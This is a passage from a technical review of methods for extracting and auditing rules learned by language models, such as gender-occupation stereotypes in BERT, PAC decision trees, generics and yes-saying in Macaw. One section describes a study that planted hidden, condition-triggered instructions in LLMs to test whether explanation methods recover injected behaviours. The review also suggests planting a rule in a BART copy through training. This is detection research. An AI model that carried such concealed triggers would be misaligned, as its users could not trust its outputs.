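Another drawback of exactness is that a single exception eliminates a rule from a Horn envelope, leaving only narrower rules that avoid the exception. A database miner, by contrast, can keep a rule that holds 95% of the time and report the 95% as its confidence. Borchmann and colleagues consider exact envelopes of real data rarely useful because special cases can lead to artificial rules.

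### Occupations and pronouns in BERT and RoBERTa

Blum and colleagues tested their approach on four masked models, the base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Every question used the template "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", with the pronoun missing. The vocabulary had five periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders, which makes 26 variables. In a membership query, the model filled in the pronoun, and the answer was "yes" if the pronoun matched the gender in the description.

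A language model can't answer an equivalence query, because it can't be relied on to find a counterexample to a list of rules. Angluin had already proposed testing the hypothesized rules on random cases instead and treating any failure as the counterexample. A hypothesis that is wrong on a share ε of cases passes q random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. If it is wrong on a fifth of cases, it has about an 11% chance of passing ten tests and a 1% chance of passing twenty. Blum and colleagues limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 of these simulated equivalence queries and made ten runs per setting for each model.

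With 200 queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models:

- nurse ∧ male → ⊥
- priest ∧ female → ⊥
- mathematician ∧ female → ⊥
- footballer ∧ female → ⊥
- banker ∧ female → ⊥

The first one means that, in the cases tested, the models never filled the gap with "he" for a nurse, whatever the period or continent.

In the two base models, the rules that appeared in at least seven of ten runs with 100 queries excluded women from all six occupations that the models associate with men, including lawyer and diplomat. The rules excluded men only from nursing, although the list also contained dancers, singers and fashion designers, whom Blum and colleagues count as female-associated. Blum and colleagues conclude that bias against women is more widespread in these models. Stereotyping was more balanced in the large models, and BERT-large also excluded men from singing and dancing.

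With 200 queries, the results for the base models were more mixed. In eight of ten runs, BERT-base excluded male dancers from South America, and in seven runs those from Europe and from North America. But it also excluded female fashion designers born between 1875 and 1925. This suggests that the base models used both pronouns for these occupations, depending on the period and place, so no simple rule about men or women could hold. Some of the large models' rules contain an exception. Every run on BERT-large produced the rule "lawyer ∧ female → Australia", which means the model used "she" for a lawyer only if the sentence placed her in Australia.

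Blum and colleagues started from the 60 occupations that earlier work had found most gender-biased in BERT-base, measured the bias again, and kept ten with a clear bias. Finding a gender rule for most of the ten is therefore a check that the method works, which is partly how they present it, but it doesn't show how common such rules are. They also wanted to know whether occupation is linked more to gender than to birth year or nationality. But the model only had to choose a pronoun, so the experiment could not have found a link between, say, footballers and South America that was independent of gender.

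The runs were slow. These are the average times in minutes for one run on a server.

| Equivalence queries | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 70 | 130 | 129 |
| 100 | 194 | 185 | 304 | 309 |
| 200 | 723 | 772 | 899 | 943 |

Ten runs of RoBERTa-large with 200 queries each would take more than six days if run one after another. Since 100 queries were enough to find the same rules in 70% of the experiments, Blum and colleagues recommend several shorter runs rather than fewer long ones.

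### How strong is the preference behind a rule?

A membership query turns the model's probabilities into a yes or a no, depending only on which pronoun is more probable. Blum and colleagues give the example of a man born in Germany in 1905 whom the database Wikidata lists as a nurse. For the matching sentence, the model gave "He" a probability of 0.070 and "She" a probability of 0.786. The answer would have been the same if the probabilities had been 0.42 and 0.44. A model that slightly prefers "she" for every nurse would therefore produce the same rule, nurse ∧ male → ⊥, as one that is nearly certain every time.

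This makes it hard to say whether the rule is an error. As a universal statement it is false, since there are male nurses. But most nurses are women, so a model that had learned the true proportion and had to guess one pronoun would choose "she" every time. A model that gave male nurses far too little probability would be mistaken about the world, yet it would yield the same rule.

A simpler measurement shows how strongly the model prefers one pronoun. Before extracting any rules, Blum and colleagues computed the probability of "He" minus that of "She" for each sentence and averaged it over each occupation. The difference is −0.716 for the nurse in the example, compared with −0.02 in the near-tie. The rules add information about combinations, such as Australian lawyers, that an average over all lawyers would hide. An auditor would want both, ideally with the probabilities printed next to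 each rule. Both measurements use a single sentence template, and Blum and colleagues cite evidence that even changing a template's tense can change the associations it finds.

### Decision trees with a guarantee

Exact learning guarantees that the extracted rules match the model perfectly. When random tests replace the equivalence queries, the guarantee is only that the rules are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Blum and colleagues capped the number of queries, so their rules lack even that guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) aims to provide one for the same kind of experiment.

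They extract a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions such as "Is the occupation nurse?" and "Is the occupation boxer?". Each path from the top of the tree to an answer can be read as a rule. They judge the tree by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model:

fidelity = (cases where tree and model agree) / (all cases)

Fidelity measures how closely the tree's answers match the model's, while accuracy compares answers with the facts. If a model calls every nurse "she", a faithful tree does too. The evaluation of Orion did not include fidelity.

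The algorithm, TREPAC, has the model classify m random sentences and then builds the tree one question at a time. It chooses the question that best separates the "he" answers from the "she" answers. It stops when the tree makes at most k mistakes on the sample, when the tree reaches a size limit, or when nothing is left to split. The guarantee depends on making m large enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

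Here |H| is the number of trees that the algorithm could have produced, ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unrepresentative sample produces a tree with a larger error. The sample size m must also be at least k/ε. The sample has to be larger if there are more possible trees, if the tree is allowed more mistakes on the sample, or if the researcher wants a smaller error or more certainty. Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, so a large enough sample gives a probability of at least 90% that the tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of cases.

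For trees with three questions and no mistakes on the sample, they count 3²² possible trees, about 31 billion, and their formula gives m = 124. The standard formula for a hypothesis without training mistakes, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, gives 132. Their result is lower because their formula has an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm when k = 0. This looks like a slip in the proof, which assumes that ε is at least ε⁰, or 1. The difference here is only eight sentences, but with a very small ε the formula would make the sample much too small.

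The experiment used the same four models and template with eight occupations: nurse, fashion designer, dancer, footballer, industrialist, boxer, singer and violinist. The most frequent rules in the trees each link one occupation to a pronoun.

| If the occupation is | the model chooses | Frequency of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | "she" | 50% |
| industrialist | "he" | 18% |
| footballer | "he" | 16% |
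| boxer | "he" | 12% |
| fashion designer | "she" | 2% |
| dancer | "she" | 2% |

The frequencies add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the rules collected. If so, the figure for nurses means that half of the rules were about nurses, not that the model chose "she" for half of the nurses. Ozaki and colleagues take the figure as a sign that nurse is the occupation most biased towards women, but it is only indirect evidence, because the frequency reflects how useful a question was for building the trees. Like the Horn rules, the trees record only which pronoun the model preferred, not how strongly.

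### When a guarantee is worth its cost

With five periods, nine places and eight occupations, the template produces 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences. Ozaki and colleagues computed 16 sample sizes for different settings. Six were larger than 360, and the largest was 546. It was feasible to ask the model about every sentence and so learn its complete behaviour on this template. They did this as a check, and counted how many of the 360 answers the trees got wrong.

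Random sampling is also inefficient here because it repeats sentences. If every sentence is equally likely, 409 draws include only about 245 of the 360 possible sentences. With that sample size and up to ten questions per tree, the trees were wrong on an average of 3 sentences for BERT-large (about 99% fidelity) and 20 for RoBERTa-base (about 94%), far better than the guaranteed 80%. Asking the model about all 360 sentences would have left no errors, and at the speed measured on a laptop it would take about 10 minutes for a base model and 19 for a large one.

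In the Horn experiment, too, the researchers could have computed the rules from a complete list of answers. The template allows 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, counting "unknown" as an option for each attribute. At the laptop speeds, the base models would answer them all in under 20 minutes and the large ones in about 35, compared with 12 to 16 hours for a single run with 200 queries.

The guarantee is also quite weak at these settings. It allows errors on 20% of the 360 sentences, or 72, and each occupation has only 45, so a tree could meet it and still be wrong on every sentence about nurses. For instance, if a model chose "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else, a tree that always answered "he" would have a fidelity of 87.5% but miss the only stereotype in the data. Borchmann and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem for Horn rules: if only a tiny share of the possible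 cases is permitted, a rule that forbids everything is almost always right.

A guarantee is worth having when there are too many sentences to ask about them all. Suppose an auditor wants to test the politician rule with 10,000 politicians, 200 countries and 50 offices, which makes 100 million combinations. The required sample size depends on how many different trees are possible, not on the number of combinations, so the auditor can keep the sample manageable by building the tree from a few general features, such as whether the politician leads a party, instead of individual names. But to be confident of catching an error that affects one politician in a hundred, the auditor would need ε below 0.01, which makes the sample at least twenty times as large as at 0.2. The guarantee applies only to sentences drawn in the same way as the sample. If the sample pairs people and offices at random,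 the result is weak evidence about the combinations that users ask about.

Neither study examined the training text. In *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, Ozaki gives this difficulty as one reason to question models instead, since outsiders often don't know what a model was trained on, and retraining can be too expensive even when they do. Questioning also reveals how a model treats combinations that never occur in the text. But a rule extracted this way doesn't show what caused it. The models may prefer "she" for nurses because the text exaggerates the share of women in nursing, or because it reflects that share correctly. Finding out which requires counts of gender and occupation in the corpus.

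### Putting the questions to generative models

BERT and RoBERTa fill in a missing word, so it is easy to have them choose between two pronouns. Models that write free text can answer ordinary questions, which allows a much wider range of rules. In *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) asked openly available models questions such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" and assembled the answers into an ontology, a formal hierarchy of concepts. They again simulated equivalence queries by random sampling, with the same ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Magnini and colleagues report in a conference poster that the models did best on common topics and on simple statements that one thing is a kind of another. The models also did better with questions in plain English than in a formal syntax.

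The models' answers were less reliable than exact learning requires. Some models tended to agree with any question that was long enough, so the researchers split long questions into shorter ones. A model could also change its answer when asked again, so the system kept only the first answer to each question. It counted any answer that was neither yes nor no as "no". *L*LM* (2024), which uses a language model as the oracle for a related learning algorithm, also counts "unsure" as "no" in its experiments with that algorithm. It allows "unsure" because a model may otherwise invent an answer to a question that its instructions don't cover.

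These repairs make sense for building an ontology, but they can mislead someone looking for a model's errors. Suppose a model accepts that every A is a B and that every B is a C, but denies that every A is a C. The system of Magnini and colleagues then records the last statement as true, because it follows from the other two. The finished ontology therefore contains a claim that the model rejected, with no record of the contradiction. An auditor would need to keep the original answers, including repeated and contradictory ones, to judge whether the model consistently favours the rule.

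## Telling a model's error from an artefact of the probe

A sound model can yield a false rule. The wording of the prompt may favour one answer whatever name goes into it, or the extraction method may combine the wrong conditions. Even a rule that describes the model correctly may not be an error, since people also say "birds fly" while knowing about penguins. Before blaming the model, an auditor should check five things:

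1. whether the rule still appears when the prompt changes
2. whether the extraction method can find a rule that someone has planted
3. whether the rule is false, rather than a fair generalisation with exceptions
4. whether the model applies the rule to known exceptions, and doesn't just say yes to everything
5. whether the tendency is stronger in the model than in the world

### How much of the answer comes from the template

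Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how far BERT-large's answers depend on the template, meaning the sentence around the names. They started from facts in LAMA, the test set of Petroni and colleagues, where the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average. They then built a second set with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often, so the top five cover only 8%. The five answers BERT gave most often made up 58% of its predictions on the first set and still made up 52% on the second, while its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

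Some of that fall occurs because a set with evenly spread answers has to include more obscure places. Hiding the subject gives better evidence of the template's influence. Cao and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "___ was born in ___" and recorded its predictions for the second gap. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the ones BERT made when the subject was included. The subject could still affect the predictions at that level of correlation. But the correct answers in the second set are evenly spread, so a model that had learned them would not keep giving the answers BERT predicts from the template alone.

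A bad prompt can also hide what a model has learned. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, and they raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts. Cao and colleagues then examined some of these prompts. For where people worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3% and "x used to work in y" only 11.0%. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.6% and "x is y citizen" scored zero. The higher-scoring prompts happened to favour answers that were common in the test set. An auditor who tries several wordings and keeps the one that gives the most striking rule would make the same mistake of choosing a prompt by its result.

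Wording has a large effect even when the meaning stays the same. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested four models, including BART, the model behind Orion, on at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations. On the question of which languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored between 3.9% and 65.4% depending on the prompt, and BART-large between 0.2% and 71.9%. The choice of name also mattered for all four models. When the researchers replaced the subject's name with another name for the same thing, the prediction stayed the same in fewer than 40% of cases on average. For example, BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".

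Their remedy is to average over many wordings and names:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here E is the model's performance, m is the model, r is the relation, p is a prompt and x is a way of naming the entities. The sum runs over all combinations of p and x. do(M = m) means the researcher sets the model, so the result reflects the model's effect rather than a lucky match between its training text and the prompt. Nobody can list every valid prompt, so Cao and colleagues drew a sample and treated all prompts and names as equally likely.

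They tested the remedy by ranking eight models 1,000 times, each time on a random choice of 20 relations. With prompts and names picked at random, the most common ranking appeared in only 5.5% of the runs. With averaging, it appeared in 68.5%. Averaging makes the result more repeatable, but the result could still be wrong, since all the prompts in the sample could share a bias. For example, "X is a politician" and "X works in politics" might both bias a model towards phrases from articles about famous politicians.

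To establish a rule, an auditor also needs a comparison with other types of entity. If BART completed "___ was the founder and president of ___" as readily for dentists as for politicians, the result would still be a fact about BART, but it would concern the phrase rather than politicians. Invented names are also useful. Some names make the answer easy to guess, which *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists as a known weakness of factual probes. A model also can't have learned any facts about a politician who doesn't exist, so its answers must come from a general tendency.

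### Planting a rule to test the extractor

Nobody has a list of the true rules in a language model, which makes it hard to tell whether an extraction method works. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, therefore planted rules in models and checked whether extraction methods could find them. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

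Each model explained between 4,179 and 10,544 topics related to climate, health and gender equality, after rating each one from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common, positive or controversial it was. A program added a hidden instruction to the explanation prompt if the topic's ratings met a certain condition. For example, the model had to write several paragraphs if it had rated the topic as uncommon and at least moderately positive. Sovrano measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of each explanation, and had a language model score three further qualities. Each pairing of a condition with a measure it should affect counted as one planted trigger, which gave 14 triggers to find.

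Sovrano compared two main methods. RuleFit, the older one, grows many small decision trees, turns every path through them into a rule, and keeps the rules that together best predict the outcome. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's own method, first estimates how much each property matters using SHAP, a technique that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. It then favours rules built on the important properties.

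Both methods return a ranked list of rules, which is scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The planted rule earns 1 point if it is first in the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. MRR@1 counts only first place, so it is the share of planted triggers for which the top rule is an exact match. Averaged over the five models, MRR@1 was 0.314 for RuleFit and 0.571 for RuleSHAP, or about 4 and 8 of the 14 triggers.

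| Planted condition | Triggers | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property below a limit | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties combined | 5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| A property rated 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Recovery was worst for conditions with gaps. RuleSHAP did no worse on combinations than on single properties, but there were too few triggers for the difference between 0.67 and 0.72 to mean much. A single decision tree, the kind of rule set that Ozaki and colleagues extracted from BERT, recovered none of the triggers exactly.

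An exact match is a strict standard, because a rule with a slightly different limit counts as a failure. Sovrano reports that most failures were near misses of this kind. Sovrano also measured whether the top rule picked out the right topics, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP is therefore better mainly at stating the condition correctly, which matters to someone who wants to read the rules.

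The results probably overstate how well both methods work. The program that added the instructions used the same eleven ratings that the extraction methods later received, so the methods always had the right terms for describing the planted conditions. Those conditions also had exact boundaries, which a tendency learned from text is unlikely to have. Even with these advantages, RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and an auditor who did not know what was planted would have had to decide which of them to take seriously.

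Testing each rule on fresh cases can narrow the list. Sovrano extracted rules from Llama 3.1 8B without planting any first, and one of them was a tendency to write more simply about common topics. On topics held back from the extraction, the rules' effects went in the predicted direction 97% of the time. This check needs no planted rules, so it could be run on almost any model, including BART.

### Checking a rule inside the network

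All the evidence so far comes from a model's answers. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, also looked for the parts of the network behind a rule. In one task, arithmetic with numbers up to 299, they first extracted rules about which problems a model gets right, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Then they looked for single neurons (here, individual values that the network computes while producing its answer) that mattered for those problems. To test a neuron, they replaced its value with its average and checked whether the model's answers changed. Finally, they extracted a rule for each influential neuron to predict which problems it affects.

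The rules for 114 of 135 influential neurons in the larger of two Qwen2 models predicted the effect well on problems held back for testing, compared with 12 of 40 in the smaller Qwen2 model and 115 of 310 in GPT-J. These counts depend a good deal on the scoring. When the researchers fitted and scored the rules on all the relevant problems together, 41 neurons passed in the larger Qwen2 model, 10 in the smaller one and 224 in GPT-J.

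The most useful part for an auditor is the control, in which Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search starting from deliberately mismatched rules, made by shuffling the outcomes before extraction. Over arithmetic and a second task, 399 neurons passed when the search started from real rules, and 124 when it started from mismatched ones. A real rule therefore helps to find the relevant neurons, but finding some neurons that fit a rule is weak evidence for it. For the politician rule, an auditor would want a neuron whose removal stops the model from calling non-founders "founder and president" while leaving its answers about real founders intact.

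### Generalisations that allow exceptions

The arrow in an extracted rule doesn't specify "all", "most" or "some". The rule "X is a bird ⇒ X flies" is false if it means "all birds fly" but acceptable if it means "birds fly". Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how widely generics differ in the exceptions they allow. "Squares have four sides" allows none, "birds fly" holds for most birds, "ducks lay eggs" holds only for a subclass, since drakes don't lay eggs, and "pit bulls attack children" holds for only a few pit bulls.

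People who accept the generic "ducks lay eggs" often also accept the false universal "all ducks lay eggs". Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that language models make the same error. The effect was strongest for generics that hold for most members of a kind, such as "birds fly". Giving the models additional knowledge reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, also found that large language models over-generalise and have some difficulty reasoning about exceptions.

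The twelve models in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* include some from 2026, but that study mostly concerns which generics models accept, not whether they turn them into universal claims. It compares the models with a formula that Ryu, Yang and Park fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to +3. P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to the kind, from −3 to +3. If only 10% of a kind have a property but it points strongly to the kind (C = 2.5), the formula gives A = 1.24, so people would tend to accept the sentence. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a sentence of this type. With the same P but C = −1, the formula gives A = −2.47, a clear rejection.

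The politician rule is false as a universal and also bad as a generic, because few politicians have founded and led an organisation, and someone who has is more likely to be in business or run a charity. The rule that provincial capitals are the largest cities is harder to fault, because it may be acceptable as a generic despite its many exceptions.

The newer models weighed the two factors in roughly the same way as people, but whether they accepted a statement depended most on whether they rated it as accurate. They still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. An auditor therefore has to ask about frequency separately, as with "Engineers are male".

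That study's nearest equivalent to a retest of over-generalisation covers only six smaller models. The researchers put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each generic and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most probable. "All" fitted best for the most widespread properties and "some" for the rarest. This suggests that the models' probabilities reflect how common a property is, but not that the models would reject "all ducks lay eggs". Whether the strongest current models over-generalise remains an open question.

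### Known exceptions and the habit of saying yes

A model that has over-generalised a rule will apply it to known exceptions, but so will a model that agrees with almost anything. Kassner and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Macaw, a question-answering model fine-tuned on about 400,000 questions and answers, to judge 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants.

Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements (its recall), but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true (its precision). At these rates, it would accept roughly 835 false statements for every 980 true ones. The false statements it accepted included "A poodle is a bathroom." *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the same work, reported a similar pattern for a related model, with 97% recall and 60% precision.

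Given these figures, Macaw's yes is clearly weak evidence of a rule. If it accepts that a poodle has a tail, this may have little to do with poodles being dogs. The figures don't mean that Macaw said yes to everything, though. A model that did would have a precision equal to the share of true statements in the set, which was well under half.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by asking about people outside the class. The table shows invented results for the question "Was this person the founder and president of an organisation?"

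| Share of "yes" answers | Politicians who were | Politicians who weren't | Poets who weren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Model with the false rule | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Model that tends to say yes | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The second and third models differ only in the last column. Asking the opposite question also helps, because a model that answers yes both to "Merkel founded her party" and to "Merkel did not found her party" is probably just agreeing.

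A model that always answers yes can get a perfect consistency score (1 − τ) on rules like "X is a dog → X has a tail", because it never breaks them. It does break rules about categories that exclude each other, such as birds and fish. The test set of Kassner and colleagues contained 388 such pairs and 1,836 ordinary rules, and Macaw's consistency on both kinds together was about 72%.

BeliefBank stores a model's answers with its confidence in each and looks for contradictions. The answers of one model, Macaw, included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". A program called a constraint solver changes the answers that conflict most with the rest, but avoids changing confident ones where possible. It rejected "a pine is a vertebrate", because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as "a pine is a tree". Changing answers in this way raised consistency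 to 96% and accuracy from 69% to 86%, with accuracy measured by a score that combines precision and recall.

The changed answers give an auditor an unreliable list of likely errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this on the grounds that rats have tails and catch mice. The solver's rules also came from outside the model. As Kassner and colleagues noted in the draft, a model that calls a swallow both a bird and a fish contradicts itself only if its own rules also exclude being both. Otherwise it has made a factual mistake, and the missing rule may be the more interesting error.

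### Comparing the model with the world

A model can apply a rule too widely without exaggerating the real gender imbalance in an occupation. The rule alone doesn't show whether the model exaggerates, as with the nurses in the pronoun experiments. To find out, an auditor needs to compare the model's probabilities with the occupation's real gender share.

The first step is to turn the two pronoun probabilities into a share:

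m = P("she") / (P("she") + P("he"))

This should be averaged over many sentences and names. The second step is to compare m with w, the real share of women in the occupation, using the odds:

exaggeration = [m / (1 − m)] / [w / (1 − w)]

A result of 1 means that the model matches the world, and a higher result means that it overstates the share of women. For a mostly male occupation, the auditor can use the men's shares instead, so that a result above 1 still means an exaggerated majority. Suppose that 90% of the people in an occupation are women, so the real odds are 9 to 1. A model that puts the women's share at 97% would have odds of about 32 to 1, exaggerating the real odds by a factor of 3.6. A model that puts it at 80% would have odds of 4 to 1 and a factor of 0.44, so it would understate the majority. Both models would still choose "she" every time and yield the rule that no man has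 this occupation.

Odds show what happens to the minority more clearly than a simple difference in percentages does. A rise from 90% to 97% looks small, but it cuts the share of men from 10% to 3%.

The way a model picks its words can also exaggerate its associations. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women, an accurate model gives "she" a probability of 90%. But a chatbot that always uses the most probable word will write "she" for everyone in that occupation, and readers will see a stereotype that is not in the probabilities. This is still a fault in the product, but it is better fixed by changing how the chatbot picks words than by changing the training text.

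The real share must be calculated for the same group of people that the prompts describe. If the prompts mention nurses born in Germany in 1905, today's workforce is the wrong comparison. For a rule about politicians, an auditor has to decide which politicians it covers before calculating the share who founded a party, because heads of government are presumably more likely to have done so than town councillors.

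### Putting the politician rule to the test

So far, the politician rule clearly passes only the third test, because it is false on any reasonable reading. Cui and Chen reported it for only one wording of the premise, a stilted one, and published no check against BART's own answers, no results for known exceptions and no comparison with real politicians.

A proper test would not take much work. An auditor could take 200 politicians whose careers are well documented, half of them founders and presidents of an organisation, and add 100 poets and 100 invented names. Five wordings for each person would make 2,000 prompts. The rule would count as BART's error only if "founder and president" were much more probable for the politicians who founded nothing than for the poets, under most of the wordings. Its average probability for all the politicians would also have to exceed the real share of founders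 and presidents in the group the sample represents. BART fills gaps with phrases instead of answering yes or no, so the auditor would have to compare "founder and president" with a fixed set of alternatives, such as "member" and "leader".

Testing Orion itself takes more work because BART doesn't follow instructions, so the auditor has to plant the rule through training. The auditor could train a copy of BART on sentences in which violinists own bakeries, then check whether Orion returns that rule from the copy but not from the original. If Orion often misses the planted rule, or finds it in both, its rule about politicians is also weak evidence about BART.

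### Who decides whether a rule is plausible

Calling a rule false involves two separate judgements. The first is how often the conclusion holds when the premise does. This is a question of fact, and the answer should come from a database or someone who knows the subject. For politicians, a count of careers is better than anyone's impression. The second is whether the rule is acceptable as a generalisation, which ordinary speakers of the language can judge best. Asking people only whether a rule is "plausible" mixes the two judgements.

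For the draft of BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues had three crowd workers rate whether each rule held always (4), usually (3), sometimes (2), rarely (1) or never (0), and averaged the scores. This scale suits rules with exceptions better than a yes or no. But an average can hide disagreement, since ratings of 4, 2 and 0 give the same result as three ratings of 2.

Language models are cheaper judges, but they may have learned the same false rule as the model being tested, from similar text. Sovrano used a language model to score three of the seven qualities measured in each explanation, but treated those scores as supplementary and repeated the main comparison without them. It would be sensible for an audit to do at least the same.

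The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each accept half of the rules and agree on 80% of them. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If they each accept 90% of the rules and again agree on 80%, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. κ is then slightly negative, and the auditor can't learn from their verdicts which rules are bad. For a five-point scale, weighted κ treats "always" against "usually" as a smaller disagreement than "always" against "never".

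The judges should not know which rules came from the model, and the list should include some clearly true rules and some clearly false ones. If the judges disagree about an extracted rule, the auditor should settle what it means or drop it before looking for its cause in the training text.

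## How an uneven corpus could produce a false rule

Cui and Chen went from false rules to the training text in a single step. They blame the politician rule on an excess of founders and presidents among the politicians in the text, which they say leads the model to assume that a politician always is one. Their other example is:

> [X] is an instance of [Y] ⇒ [X] is a lower house of [Y]

Here they think the model tends to produce descriptions of political entities because such entities appear too often in the corpus as a whole.

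Their case consists of these two examples, with no counts from any text. But both explanations fit a simple mechanism that makes testable predictions.

### From a mix of people to a rule

Suppose that a premise p fits entities of several types, and that a phrase h suits some types better than others. The strength of the rule p ⇒ h is then

P(h | p) = Σ P(h | t) · P(t | p)

where the sum runs over the types t. P(t | p) is the share of type t among the entities that fit the premise, and P(h | t) is the probability of the phrase for an entity of that type. This is Orion's score with the pairs sorted into groups. Cui and Chen's explanation of the politician rule amounts to a claim that the text gives the model the wrong P(t | p).

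Here is an invented example for the phrase "was the founder and president of".

| Type of politician | Share in the world | Share in the text | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Others | 95% | 60% | 0.01 |

With the shares in the world, the strength of the rule is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.035. With the shares in the text, it is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.206. The rule becomes about six times as strong, even if every sentence in the text is true. For the shares to differ this much, the text must contain about 13 times as many sentences about each founder as about each other politician. This is plausible if the founders include heads of state and the others include town councillors.

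A strength of 0.206 is far from "always", but a phrase can top Orion's list without being probable, as long as it scores higher than the other phrases. Suppose that "was elected to the parliament of" has a probability of 0.05 for founders and 0.1 for other politicians. With founders' real-world share of politicians, it scores 0.098, well above the founder phrase. With their share in the text, it scores 0.08, below the founder phrase. The founder phrase ranks higher once founders make up more than a sixth of the politicians in the text, so a much milder skew than 40% would be enough.

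The example also shows that a model can yield a false rule while making few errors about individual politicians. Real founders contribute 0.200 of the 0.206 probability, so the model rarely describes anyone else as a founder and could pass a test on politicians who founded nothing. The rule would then be an accurate summary of an unrepresentative sample. The skew leads to errors about individuals when the model has learned little about a particular name and its answer reflects the average politician in its training text. It would then give the founder phrase a probability of 0.206 for an obscure backbencher, when the right figure is 0.01.

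### One skewed class or a skewed corpus

The lower-house rule needs a further step, because Cui and Chen blame the mix of entities in the whole corpus. Bayes' rule connects that mix to the mix under a particular premise:

P(t | p) = P(p | t) · P(t) / Σ P(p | t′) · P(t′)

P(t) is the share of type t in the corpus, P(p | t) is how likely the premise is for an entity of that type, and the sum is over all types t′.

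"X is an instance of Y" fits almost anything, so P(p | t) is about the same for every type and cancels out. If a tenth of the entities in the text are political bodies, a tenth of the candidates for X are too. A specific premise removes most of this influence of frequency in the text. If "X is a species of Y" is a thousand times less likely to fit a political body than anything else, political bodies make up only about 0.01% of the candidates.

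An excess of founders among politicians should therefore distort rules about politicians but not rules about rivers or radio stations. An excess of political entities across the corpus should make political phrases in general more likely under many unrelated premises, especially vague ones. Cui and Chen's explanation does not account for why "lower house" appears rather than "party" or "ministry".

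### Checking the predictions against Orion's other rules

Cui and Chen's appendix lists ten of Orion's hypotheses for each of eight premises, including premises about broadcasting, jobs and sports events. None of these hypotheses mentions a legislature, and only one, "was elected from", concerns elections. This is only weak evidence against a corpus-wide excess of politics, because most of the premises are specific.

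The appendix also lists 50 hypotheses for a premise about ethnic groups. Nine concern voting, which fits the idea that the training text contains too much politics. But at least six concern moths or butterflies, such as "is a monotypic moth genus found in". Imbalance could explain these too, since English Wikipedia has many short articles about moth species and Orion's further training used Wikipedia. But almost any stray output could be explained this way, so the diagnosis needs a count from the training text.

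"Was the founder and president of" appears again under the premise "X is the founder of Y". It is much more reasonable there, but the repetition suggests that it may be a common way for Orion to link a person to an organisation. The same list contains the broken phrase "was the founder and the of", as if the phrase model were filling in a template that begins "was the founder and". Cui and Chen print the phrases without their probabilities, so readers cannot tell from the appendix whether "founder and president" is more strongly associated with politicians than with other people.

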